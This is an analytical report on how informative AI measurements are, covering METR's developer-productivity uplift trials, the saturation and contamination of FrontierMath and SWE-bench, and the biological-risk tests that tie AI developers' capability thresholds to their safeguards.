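METR's task horizons describe what an AI system can do by itself on tasks METR chose. They don't show how much the system helps people with their own work. An uplift trial measures this directly by comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help. Uplift trials were the first example listed in Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for studies of AI's real-world impact. They are slow and expensive because people have to do real work while someone records how long it takes. But AI companies can't easily train a model to do well in one, and the results can contradict benchmarks.

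### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had over a million lines of code.

The developers listed tasks they meant to do, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, METR simulated a coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. They reported their own working time and usually recorded their screens. The 246 tasks took two hours on average, so at $150 an hour the developers' pay came to about $74,000, excluding the cost of METR's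 staff.

METR wanted to estimate

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saved time. METR also asked outside experts to predict S, and paid them more for accurate predictions.

| | Change in working time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% |
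| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

The interval barely excludes zero, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the savings the experts expected are far outside the interval. The raw averages differed by 34%. METR's estimate is lower because the jobs with AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR used the developers' predictions to adjust for this.

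Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five: the developers expected too much of AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

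Critics replied that the developers were still learning to use Cursor, which only 44% of them had tried before. METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use, but it could not rule out gains that take months to appear.

### The gap between belief and measurement

David Rein, one of the paper's authors, had doubted that the trial was worth running, because he thought AI would obviously speed developers up. For someone who is 95% sure of this, even a perfect trial provides only 0.29 bits of information on average, but it provides 4.3 bits if it shows the opposite. An overconfident expert will therefore undervalue a trial that could prove him wrong. A funder should be wary of such confidence when it rests on benchmarks and people's impressions, which the trial is meant to check.

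The estimates developers gave afterwards were probably more informative than the slowdown itself. They thought they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they had worked about 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was too high by a factor of about 1.5. They could still tell long jobs from short ones, as their predictions of how long each job would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it). Nate Rush, who co-led the study, said in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study did not fully explain why they misjudged AI's effect.

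The overestimate in METR's trial matters because forecasters often rely on AI companies' surveys of their own staff. In April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that AI made them four times as fast at coding. If they overestimated by the same factor as METR's developers, AI actually made them about 2.7 times as fast. Nobody knows whether that factor applies to other people and newer tools, but before the trial few forecasters had measurements that justified discounting such surveys.

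The trial also suggested why benchmarks can mislead. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for tasks in several of the same projects. The agents typically left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow the project's formatting rules. Someone would have to fix these problems before the project could accept the code, but a benchmark that checked only whether the code worked would still give it full marks.

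### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 jobs. In a February 2026 post (METR, 2026), it reported two estimates that it did not trust: jobs took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original trial (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for 47 new ones (−15% to +9%).

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some jobs for fear that the coin toss would mean doing them without AI, and one never finished a job without it. Another avoided submitting jobs that AI could do in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made more people decline.

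Random assignment can't correct for jobs that never enter the trial. Suppose a developer's jobs would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time needed for a third of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 17% of the developer's time. If he keeps half of the jobs that AI helps with out of the trial, the trial will find a saving of only 10%.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analysed METR's data and found some support for this concern. In the re-analysis, AI reduced the time jobs took by 6% overall, but by 12% on jobs that developers had expected it to shorten substantially.

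Another problem was that developers often worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long each job had taken. METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its results were probably a lower bound. It called the results "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

Some readers missed these cautions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, noticed people presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) wrongly states that the original group's estimate was essentially unchanged, when it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less.

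### Larger studies without random assignment

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it is merged.

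The company reached its target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. METR's 2025 trial could not have detected such a slow gain. But He and colleagues found almost no gain in the company's older code, which fits METR's result for mature projects.

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and more reviewers approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, so there was no clear sign that the average change had got worse. But developers were making many more changes, so the number they undid probably rose.

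The working paper *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, May 2026) estimates the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work independently. It uses data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub.

| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
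| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to the work people still have to do at each stage, such as reviewing code. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other. If the two had equal weight in production, doubling the code with no more human effort would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

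A forecaster should therefore be careful about inferring faster AI research from faster coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a note for METR, Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

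These studies are weaker evidence of causation than a randomised trial. The study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and adjusted for company-wide trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with someone similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They found no sign that the groups had been diverging before adoption, and they ran the same analysis on non-AI tools as a check. But a developer might start using AI just as a busy project begins, and neither method can fully separate the effect of AI from that of the project. He and colleagues were confident that sustained AI use raised output, but not confident about the size of the increase.

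Random assignment removes that doubt, but it doesn't guarantee precision. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three company trials that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers an autocomplete tool. Developers with the tool completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which implies a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%. METR's interval was about as wide even though its trial had only 16 developers, largely because it compared jobs done by the same people and adjusted for difficulty. METR also measured time on jobs that developers had defined in advance, rather than the number of tasks completed, because AI can inflate that number if people divide their work into smaller pieces.

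### Who used the results

The clearest effect was on timeline forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo said METR's 2025 trial had lengthened his timelines somewhat. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), his group, the AI Futures Project, lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025. A member explained in the comments that the original estimate was too high because the group had made it before METR's trial came out.

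The follow-up had less influence. It was not among the reasons that the group gave for shortening its timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two months after METR published it. By August, however, the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to coding speed-up than to task horizons. In its simplest version of this method, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate, so

waiting time = doubling time × log₂[ (speed-up required − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1) ]

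Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Together they give a wait of 21 months. The wait would be 33 months if the present speed-up were 1.2, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which is the figure for METR's new recruits and roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound.

Under these assumptions, a reliable trial would have considerable value because it could move the forecast by a year or more. But METR's follow-up provided only a lower bound, and Kokotajlo relied partly on Anthropic's staff surveys to estimate the current speed-up and its growth rate. He accepted that the staff probably overestimated the speed-up, but argued that this would affect the growth estimate less if their bias had stayed about the same.

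Changed decisions are much harder to find. The company that He and colleagues studied set its target before METR published its result. The economists Demirer and colleagues cite the trial as part of a mixed body of evidence, so they knew of it, but the citation doesn't show that it changed their expectations. The sources reviewed here document no case of a company buying fewer AI tools, or an official changing a policy, because of the trial. This is only weak evidence that none did, since companies rarely publish their reasons for such choices.

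After the 2025 result, METR became more pessimistic about using simple staff surveys to monitor whether AI was speeding up research inside AI companies. It began redesigning its trials after the follow-up.

### Rigour and delay

METR's trial probably had little steering effect. A company can't train a model on jobs that nobody has listed yet, and the trial did not rank models against one another, so companies had no score to advertise. Becker and colleagues described weaknesses that a company could fix, such as missing tests, but AI companies already learn about these from their customers. Cursor, for example, records how many of its suggestions users accept. A company that improved its result in such a trial would probably have made AI more useful for real work, which is the acceleration that some funders fear.

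METR collected the trial's data between February and June 2025 and published the results in July. If task horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.4-fold in five months, so the tools at the end of such a trial may be much better than those at the start. By early 2026, METR no longer considered the 19% slowdown a good guide to current tools. In February 2026, however, it still cited the trial's evidence that developers misjudge AI's help as a reason to distrust very high self-reported speed-ups.

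Epoch AI asked AI models to estimate how long an engineer would have needed, without AI, to make the changes in a public OpenAI code repository. This takes far less time than a trial, but it relies on the models' estimates and has no comparison group.

The hazard example gives a rough idea of how much delay is worth accepting. The test that was right 80% of the time had a decision value of 7.6, while a quicker test that is right 65% of the time has a value of 2.8. If the two cost the same and the quicker test is certain to arrive before the decision, the slower test is the better choice when it has more than a 37% chance of arriving in time.

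METR's proposals for future work include shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, trials in which everyone does the same tasks, and trials that randomly assign each developer, instead of each task, to work with or without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop developers from holding some back from the trial, but the tasks would be less like their real work. Assigning by developer would also solve that problem, but even more people might refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise.

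Higher pay may be the cheapest improvement. If the follow-up's 800 jobs took two hours each, like those in the first trial, paying $150 an hour would have cost about $160,000 more than paying $50. That might have kept more of the heaviest AI users in the trial, though METR thought developers stayed away mainly because they had come to expect more of AI.

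## FrontierMath and SWE-bench as sources of information and as targets

Developers can train for a public benchmark much more easily than for an uplift trial. The benchmark comes with fixed tasks and a program that grades the answers, so developers can use it to supply the problems and rewards for reinforcement learning.

People who argue about whether benchmarks steer AI development often conflate three claims: that scores rose fast, that developers optimised for the benchmark, and that this optimisation made AI more capable in general sooner. Scores can rise even if no developer targets the benchmark, and targeting it doesn't necessarily speed up progress on anything else. Enough evidence exists to consider each claim separately for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and SWE-bench, a test of software repair that Karthik Narasimhan's group helped create.

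### OpenAI's part in FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Mathematicians had written hundreds of original problems for it, nearly all of which remain unpublished. A program checks each answer, so nobody has to read a proof, and the answers are often very large whole numbers that models can't easily guess. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which Epoch AI launched in July 2025, originally had 50 research-level problems. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) describes the meeting in Berkeley where he and about thirty others set out to write them. One public example has an answer of some seventy digits, and he thinks most mathematicians outside number theory could not understand the question.

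The first models Epoch AI tested solved about 2% of FrontierMath problems. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 had scored 25%, and a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI was involved.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before the o3 announcement. Its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them never heard this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake in the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not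 to train on the problems. One contributor doubted that even a written promise would help, since nobody outside the company could easily check it.

Epoch AI's main safeguard is a held-out set. OpenAI has all 290 unpublished problems in the original Tiers 1 to 3, but not the solutions to 53 of them. In the original Tier 4, it has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20. The held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model. Forecasters therefore had to rely on a score from OpenAI, which was selling the model and owned the test.

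### From 5% to saturation in 14 months

When Tier 4 launched, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. GPT-5 Pro set a record of 13% that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. In May, a Google system of cooperating AI agents solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%. Epoch AI's staff entered the problems themselves, so the system's developers never saw them, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September. It then solved the last problem that no model had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

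Changes to the test account for some of this rise. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they read and write) per problem in November 2025 because newer models kept running out. The Google system had no token limit.

Many of the problems also contained errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and in June Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If no model could have been marked correct on those 19, the Google system's 23 correct answers came from about 30 sound problems, a success rate of roughly three-quarters. Repairing the test could then account for more than half of the apparent jump from 48% to 97.6%. That share is probably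 near the upper limit, because some of the errors may not have affected the marking.

Models went from solving almost none of the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems to almost all of them in 14 months, though Epoch AI had suggested that some might resist AI for decades. A funder who had paid for Tier 4 to inform a decision in 2027 would no longer be able to use it to tell the best systems apart.

### What people learned from the scores

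Forecasters predicted Tier 4 scores directly. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* matched a question in a survey of forecasts for 2026. In May, traders gave a 4% chance that the best score would reach 90% by the end of the year, and thought 60% to 70% most likely. Learning that an event with a forecast probability of 4% has happened provides 4.6 bits of information. However, part of the traders' surprise was about the number of faulty problems, which had held scores down.

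In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI counted the problems that models had solved at least once in many attempts, to estimate how high scores could go without better models. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. Some of the other problems may have seemed out of reach only because the answers on file were wrong.

Progress on FrontierMath matters more if it predicts something else. Most participants in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk expected to learn little about that risk from AI solving novel mathematics problems. FrontierMath was more useful for forecasting how AI would affect mathematics. Scores were climbing quickly by January 2026, and the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. By August, mathematicians could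 see what AI was doing without a benchmark, so the scores were most informative in the months before.

FrontierMath results could also mislead. Yang-Hui He concluded from Tier 4 that AI could solve a well-defined research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time. But every Tier 4 problem has an answer that its author already knew. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tested five AI systems on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. These problems are well defined, though they are not typical of research problems either, because Bloom picked them partly for their difficulty.

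Decisions that depended on the scores are hard to find. The number theorist Ken Ono, who wrote the seventy-digit example, left academia for an AI company in December 2025, and Yang-Hui He guesses that seeing AI solve such problems persuaded Ono to leave. Epoch AI responded to the rising scores by collecting problems that nobody had solved. About 500 mathematicians and physicists met in five cities in May 2026 to propose more of them. No government or developer appears to have said that it changed a safeguard or a budget because of a FrontierMath score.

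### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from the public records of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, but not the tests, and has to change the code to fix the fault. It passes if the new code satisfies tests that the original code failed and doesn't break anything that already worked. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

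In 2024 OpenAI paid for a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the problems, with three people checking each one, and OpenAI published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon reported scores on it whenever they released a leading model. The scores could also have informed safety decisions, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards, includes tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering. OpenAI has not said that any safeguard depended on a particular score.

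The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct repairs that used another name.

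These faults make a perfect score suspicious. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 problems were faulty, so a system that solved only the sound problems would score about 84%. To score much higher, it would have to guess hidden requirements or already have information about them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced the setting that the hidden tests required.

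OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems. All three could reproduce original repairs or details of the problem text. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a repair and its exact line numbers when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI concluded that better scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it found fewer and milder signs of such exposure.

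OpenAI trusted SWE-bench Verified as a measure for 18 months, and the original benchmark went from scores under 2% to retirement in about 28 months. FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months. Someone planning a public benchmark of coding or mathematics should probably expect one to two years of useful life unless it is much harder than these were. The choice of testing software can also shift scores even when the models don't change, as happened when Epoch AI upgraded its software in February 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

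### Whether developers aimed at the benchmarks

The held-out problems in FrontierMath offer a direct test of whether OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares how GPT-5.4 Pro did on the two parts:

| | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

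The differences have opposite signs and neither is statistically significant, so they provide no evidence that the model had memorised the solutions. But with so few held-out problems, the 95% interval for the difference in Tiers 1 to 3 runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

The results of OpenAI's rivals are better evidence. Only OpenAI had access to the problems, yet Google's system held the Tier 4 record in May, and Yang-Hui He reports that Anthropic's latest models were close behind OpenAI's by September. OpenAI has also denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. Its access may have helped, but the scores can be explained without it.

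Performance on unsolved problems is also evidence against memorisation, because no company could have trained a model on solutions that did not exist. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of Epoch AI's open problems when it came out. By the autumn of 2026, the collection had 49 problems, of which AI systems had solved five without human help and another five with it.

Developers may still have targeted FrontierMath. A company could hire mathematicians to write similar problems and train on those, which would raise scores on the held-out and accessible parts equally. Companies also value the publicity from high scores. The fourth sentence of OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, is about the model's 98% score on Tier 4, and the next is about full or nearly full marks on two other benchmarks.

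The evidence that people trained models for the task is much stronger for SWE-bench. Jimenez and colleagues did so in the original paper, with a model called SWE-Llama. They also meant the benchmark to steer research, and wrote that advances on it would be steps towards more practical, intelligent and autonomous models. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes how to train small models to repair code and reports results on SWE-bench Verified. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended the benchmark to seven other languages and released 4,723 more problems for reinforcement learning. R2E-Gym, from the Berkeley group that Open Philanthropy funded, has a similar purpose.

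These are published research projects, and leading companies disclose far less about what they train on. The memorised repairs do not settle whether developers targeted SWE-bench, because models can be contaminated, meaning they have seen the answers, without any developer having aimed at the benchmark. The 12 projects are popular, and a developer collecting public code would have included them even if nobody had built SWE-bench.

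### Whether capability arrived sooner

One way to detect optimisation for a benchmark is to compare progress on it with progress on an equally difficult test that developers don't know about:

targeting effect = gain on the public benchmark − gain on the unpublicised test

Suppose scores on a public benchmark rise from 20% to 60% while scores on a secret test of the same skill rise from 20% to 50%. Then 10 points of the public gain did not carry over to the secret test. METR made this kind of check when it compared its public and private tasks.

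The other 30 points are harder to interpret, because they could reflect progress that would have happened anyway or a skill that models gained from training for the benchmark and that also helped on the secret test. The better such training generalises, the smaller the difference between the two tests. A difference of zero is therefore consistent with both a benchmark that influenced nobody and one that sped up the whole field. Telling these apart would require knowing how fast AI would have improved without the benchmark.

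Several commenters on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thought the benchmark had sped up AI even if OpenAI never trained on it. They argued that a company that owns the problems can test many small models and partly trained versions on them and keep the changes that help, whereas scoring a finished model only shows the company its progress. They also thought good hard problems with reliable answers were scarcer than training data. Another commenter asked why a few hundred problems would matter to a company that already had a vast supply of hard ones. A third explained the worry in detail but still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm, because informing the world was worth some acceleration. A critic gave that view less than a 15% chance of being right.

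Mathematics was a target long before FrontierMath. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, remembered colleagues jumping up and down about five years ago when a model scored 55% on a test of school arithmetic. Developers also have other ways to mark a model's work automatically. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, lets a computer check whether each step follows, so a model can practise on as many formal statements as its developer can supply. Epoch AI's general capability index began to rise faster in early 2024, before either FrontierMath or SWE-bench Verified existed.

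The case for acceleration is somewhat stronger for SWE-bench. It appeared when few tests of realistic software work existed, and other researchers copied its format to produce training problems. But companies already had a commercial reason to improve their models' coding, and customers would have told them where their tools failed.

A rough estimate of the acceleration needs two quantities. If a benchmark makes progress faster by a fraction g, and something equivalent would otherwise have appeared s months later, then

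months gained ≈ g × s

In an invented example, a benchmark that makes progress 10% faster and arrives six months before a substitute brings capability forward by about 18 days. If it instead made progress 30% faster and had no substitute for two years, it would bring capability forward by about seven months. The effect depends heavily on how soon a substitute would arrive.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that substitutes would have come quickly. It published Verified within a year of the original SWE-bench, and it paid for FrontierMath, which one LessWrong commenter estimated cost between $400,000 and $2 million. A company willing to do this could have commissioned similar problems elsewhere. Its behaviour also suggests that g is not zero, since OpenAI presumably expected some return on its money. But it may mostly have wanted publicity or a reliable measure of its own progress, and only its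 internal records would show how often staff used the scores to choose between training methods.

On this evidence, FrontierMath probably brought general capability forward by weeks at most, and SWE-bench perhaps by somewhat more. These are guesses about g and s, which nobody has measured.

Funders could collect better evidence on future benchmarks by commissioning comparable tasks in, say, twenty kinds of office work, publishing ten kinds chosen at random and keeping the other ten secret. If models then improved faster on the published kinds, publication would be the likely cause. The difference would give a lower limit on the steering effect, because it would miss any benefit that spread to all twenty kinds. Funders would have to test models without letting their developers collect the secret tasks, and keep paying for tests whose results few outsiders could check.

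## Biological-risk tests and the safeguards of AI developers

Several developers have stated in advance which biological abilities would require them to strengthen a model's safeguards, whereas none had promised to do anything at a particular FrontierMath score. A funder can therefore look up what a biology test result is supposed to change and check whether that change happened.

### How a threshold turns a result into a decision

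Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. These policies center on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must use stronger safeguards. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, all its models had ASL-2 safeguards, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests. A model required ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

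Such a policy raises a test's decision value mainly by raising its uptake, the probability that a named decision-maker sees the result, believes it and uses it. The 80% test in the hazard example was worth 7.6 to someone certain to use it. If a company's managers had a 30% chance of using it, it would be worth 2.3. A binding policy that raised the chance to 90% would make it worth 6.8. The policy also specifies the action to take, which Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for benchmarks left open.

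But no test directly measures whether a model would help someone make a weapon, so developers need a rule for unclear results. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had to use the higher level of safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Under this "cannot rule out" standard, a developer has to show that a model is safe before using the lower level. The standard makes sense when needless safeguards would do much less harm than a missed danger, as in the version of the hazard example with cheap safeguards.

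In its system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's tests, Anthropic explained that most of its evaluations were meant to rule out a danger, and that tests that can show a danger is present are harder to run and usually involve trials with people. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a rule-out evaluation has decision value only while a model might still score low enough to rule out the danger. Once every new model scores too high for that, the developer applies the safeguards regardless of the exact score.

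### The tests of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers and used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 with ASL-2 safeguards.

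The system card reports how both models did on biological tests for the ASL-3 threshold. These are some of the results:

| Test | Line set in advance | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on written plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 64% |
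| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Specialists' knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Approaching it |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the plans average scores of 25% without Claude, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, and every participant made critical errors.

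Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the line of 2.8, on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the threshold out. The small size of the trial supports that judgement. The system card reports plus or minus 13 points for each of the two averages. If that is the standard deviation among about nine people, a rough 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If it is the standard error, the interval is much wider.

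The trial also had almost no chance of showing that the threshold had been crossed. Since the control group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as much, below the line of 5 times. Anthropic's alternative line, a rise of 80 percentage points, was also out of reach. Before paying for a trial, a funder can ask what the highest possible result would be and whether anyone would act on it.

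The other evidence was mixed. Opus 4 did much better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the long virology tasks, and specialists who questioned it for three days found substantially more risk in some areas. But it did slightly worse on the knowledge questions, which Anthropic considered unreliable because people had to grade the answers. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards.

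According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided, after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to give its next most advanced model stronger safeguards, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. It wanted to be ready before the safeguards were required and to start improving them through use. The tests of Opus 4 therefore probably had little influence on whether that model got ASL-3 safeguards.

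Tests had more influence on two other decisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, which was part of why Anthropic expected later models to approach the threshold. Tests also allowed Anthropic to release Sonnet 4 without the extra safeguards. If Sonnet 4 had scored as high as Opus 4, Anthropic would presumably have had to protect both models the same way.

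### OpenAI's precaution in July 2025

Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in biology. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for models in this class because they could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

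OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company lacked "definitive evidence" of this ability and was taking a precautionary approach. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card used almost the same words about gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5. OpenAI later took a similar approach to cyber risks.

The test results alone can't explain why OpenAI classed ChatGPT agent as High but not o3. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, points out that the agent performed about as well as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations. OpenAI may have thought that the agent's ability to act on the web added risk, or it may have waited to class a model as High until its safeguards were ready.

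According to the post, OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to argue that a system was safe, whereas earlier it could argue that its models lacked dangerous abilities. This affects which measurements are worth making. Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, another test of the model's knowledge is unlikely to change what the developer does, but a test that finds a way around the safeguards could lead it to repair them or delay a release.

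### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these knowledge tests is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published in April 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which cover practical problems in virology laboratories, such as what went wrong in an experiment, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the hardest format, which Anthropic used, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

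This marking is so strict that the experts averaged 22.1%. SecureBio also compared models with individual experts on questions in the experts' own specialties. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of these experts, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post by a member of the team behind a later laboratory trial.

Anthropic set its threshold on the VCT at the experts' average score. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was on sale before SecureBio published the test, scored above that. The VCT therefore could not have shown, at any time after publication, that Anthropic's best model was below the threshold. Anthropic called the test saturated, although it can still distinguish between models that score well above such a low threshold. A benchmark can stop informing a decision long before the best systems reach full marks, so a funder should estimate its useful life from the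 score at which someone would act.

Developers still cite the test. Anthropic says that the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit set up by major AI companies, shares it among them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from November 2026, gives results only for questions that don't need images. In the version of the test it describes, these are 107 of the 279 questions, and experts averaged 21.1% on them. The report places Beam "among the highest-performing models" on the knowledge tested.

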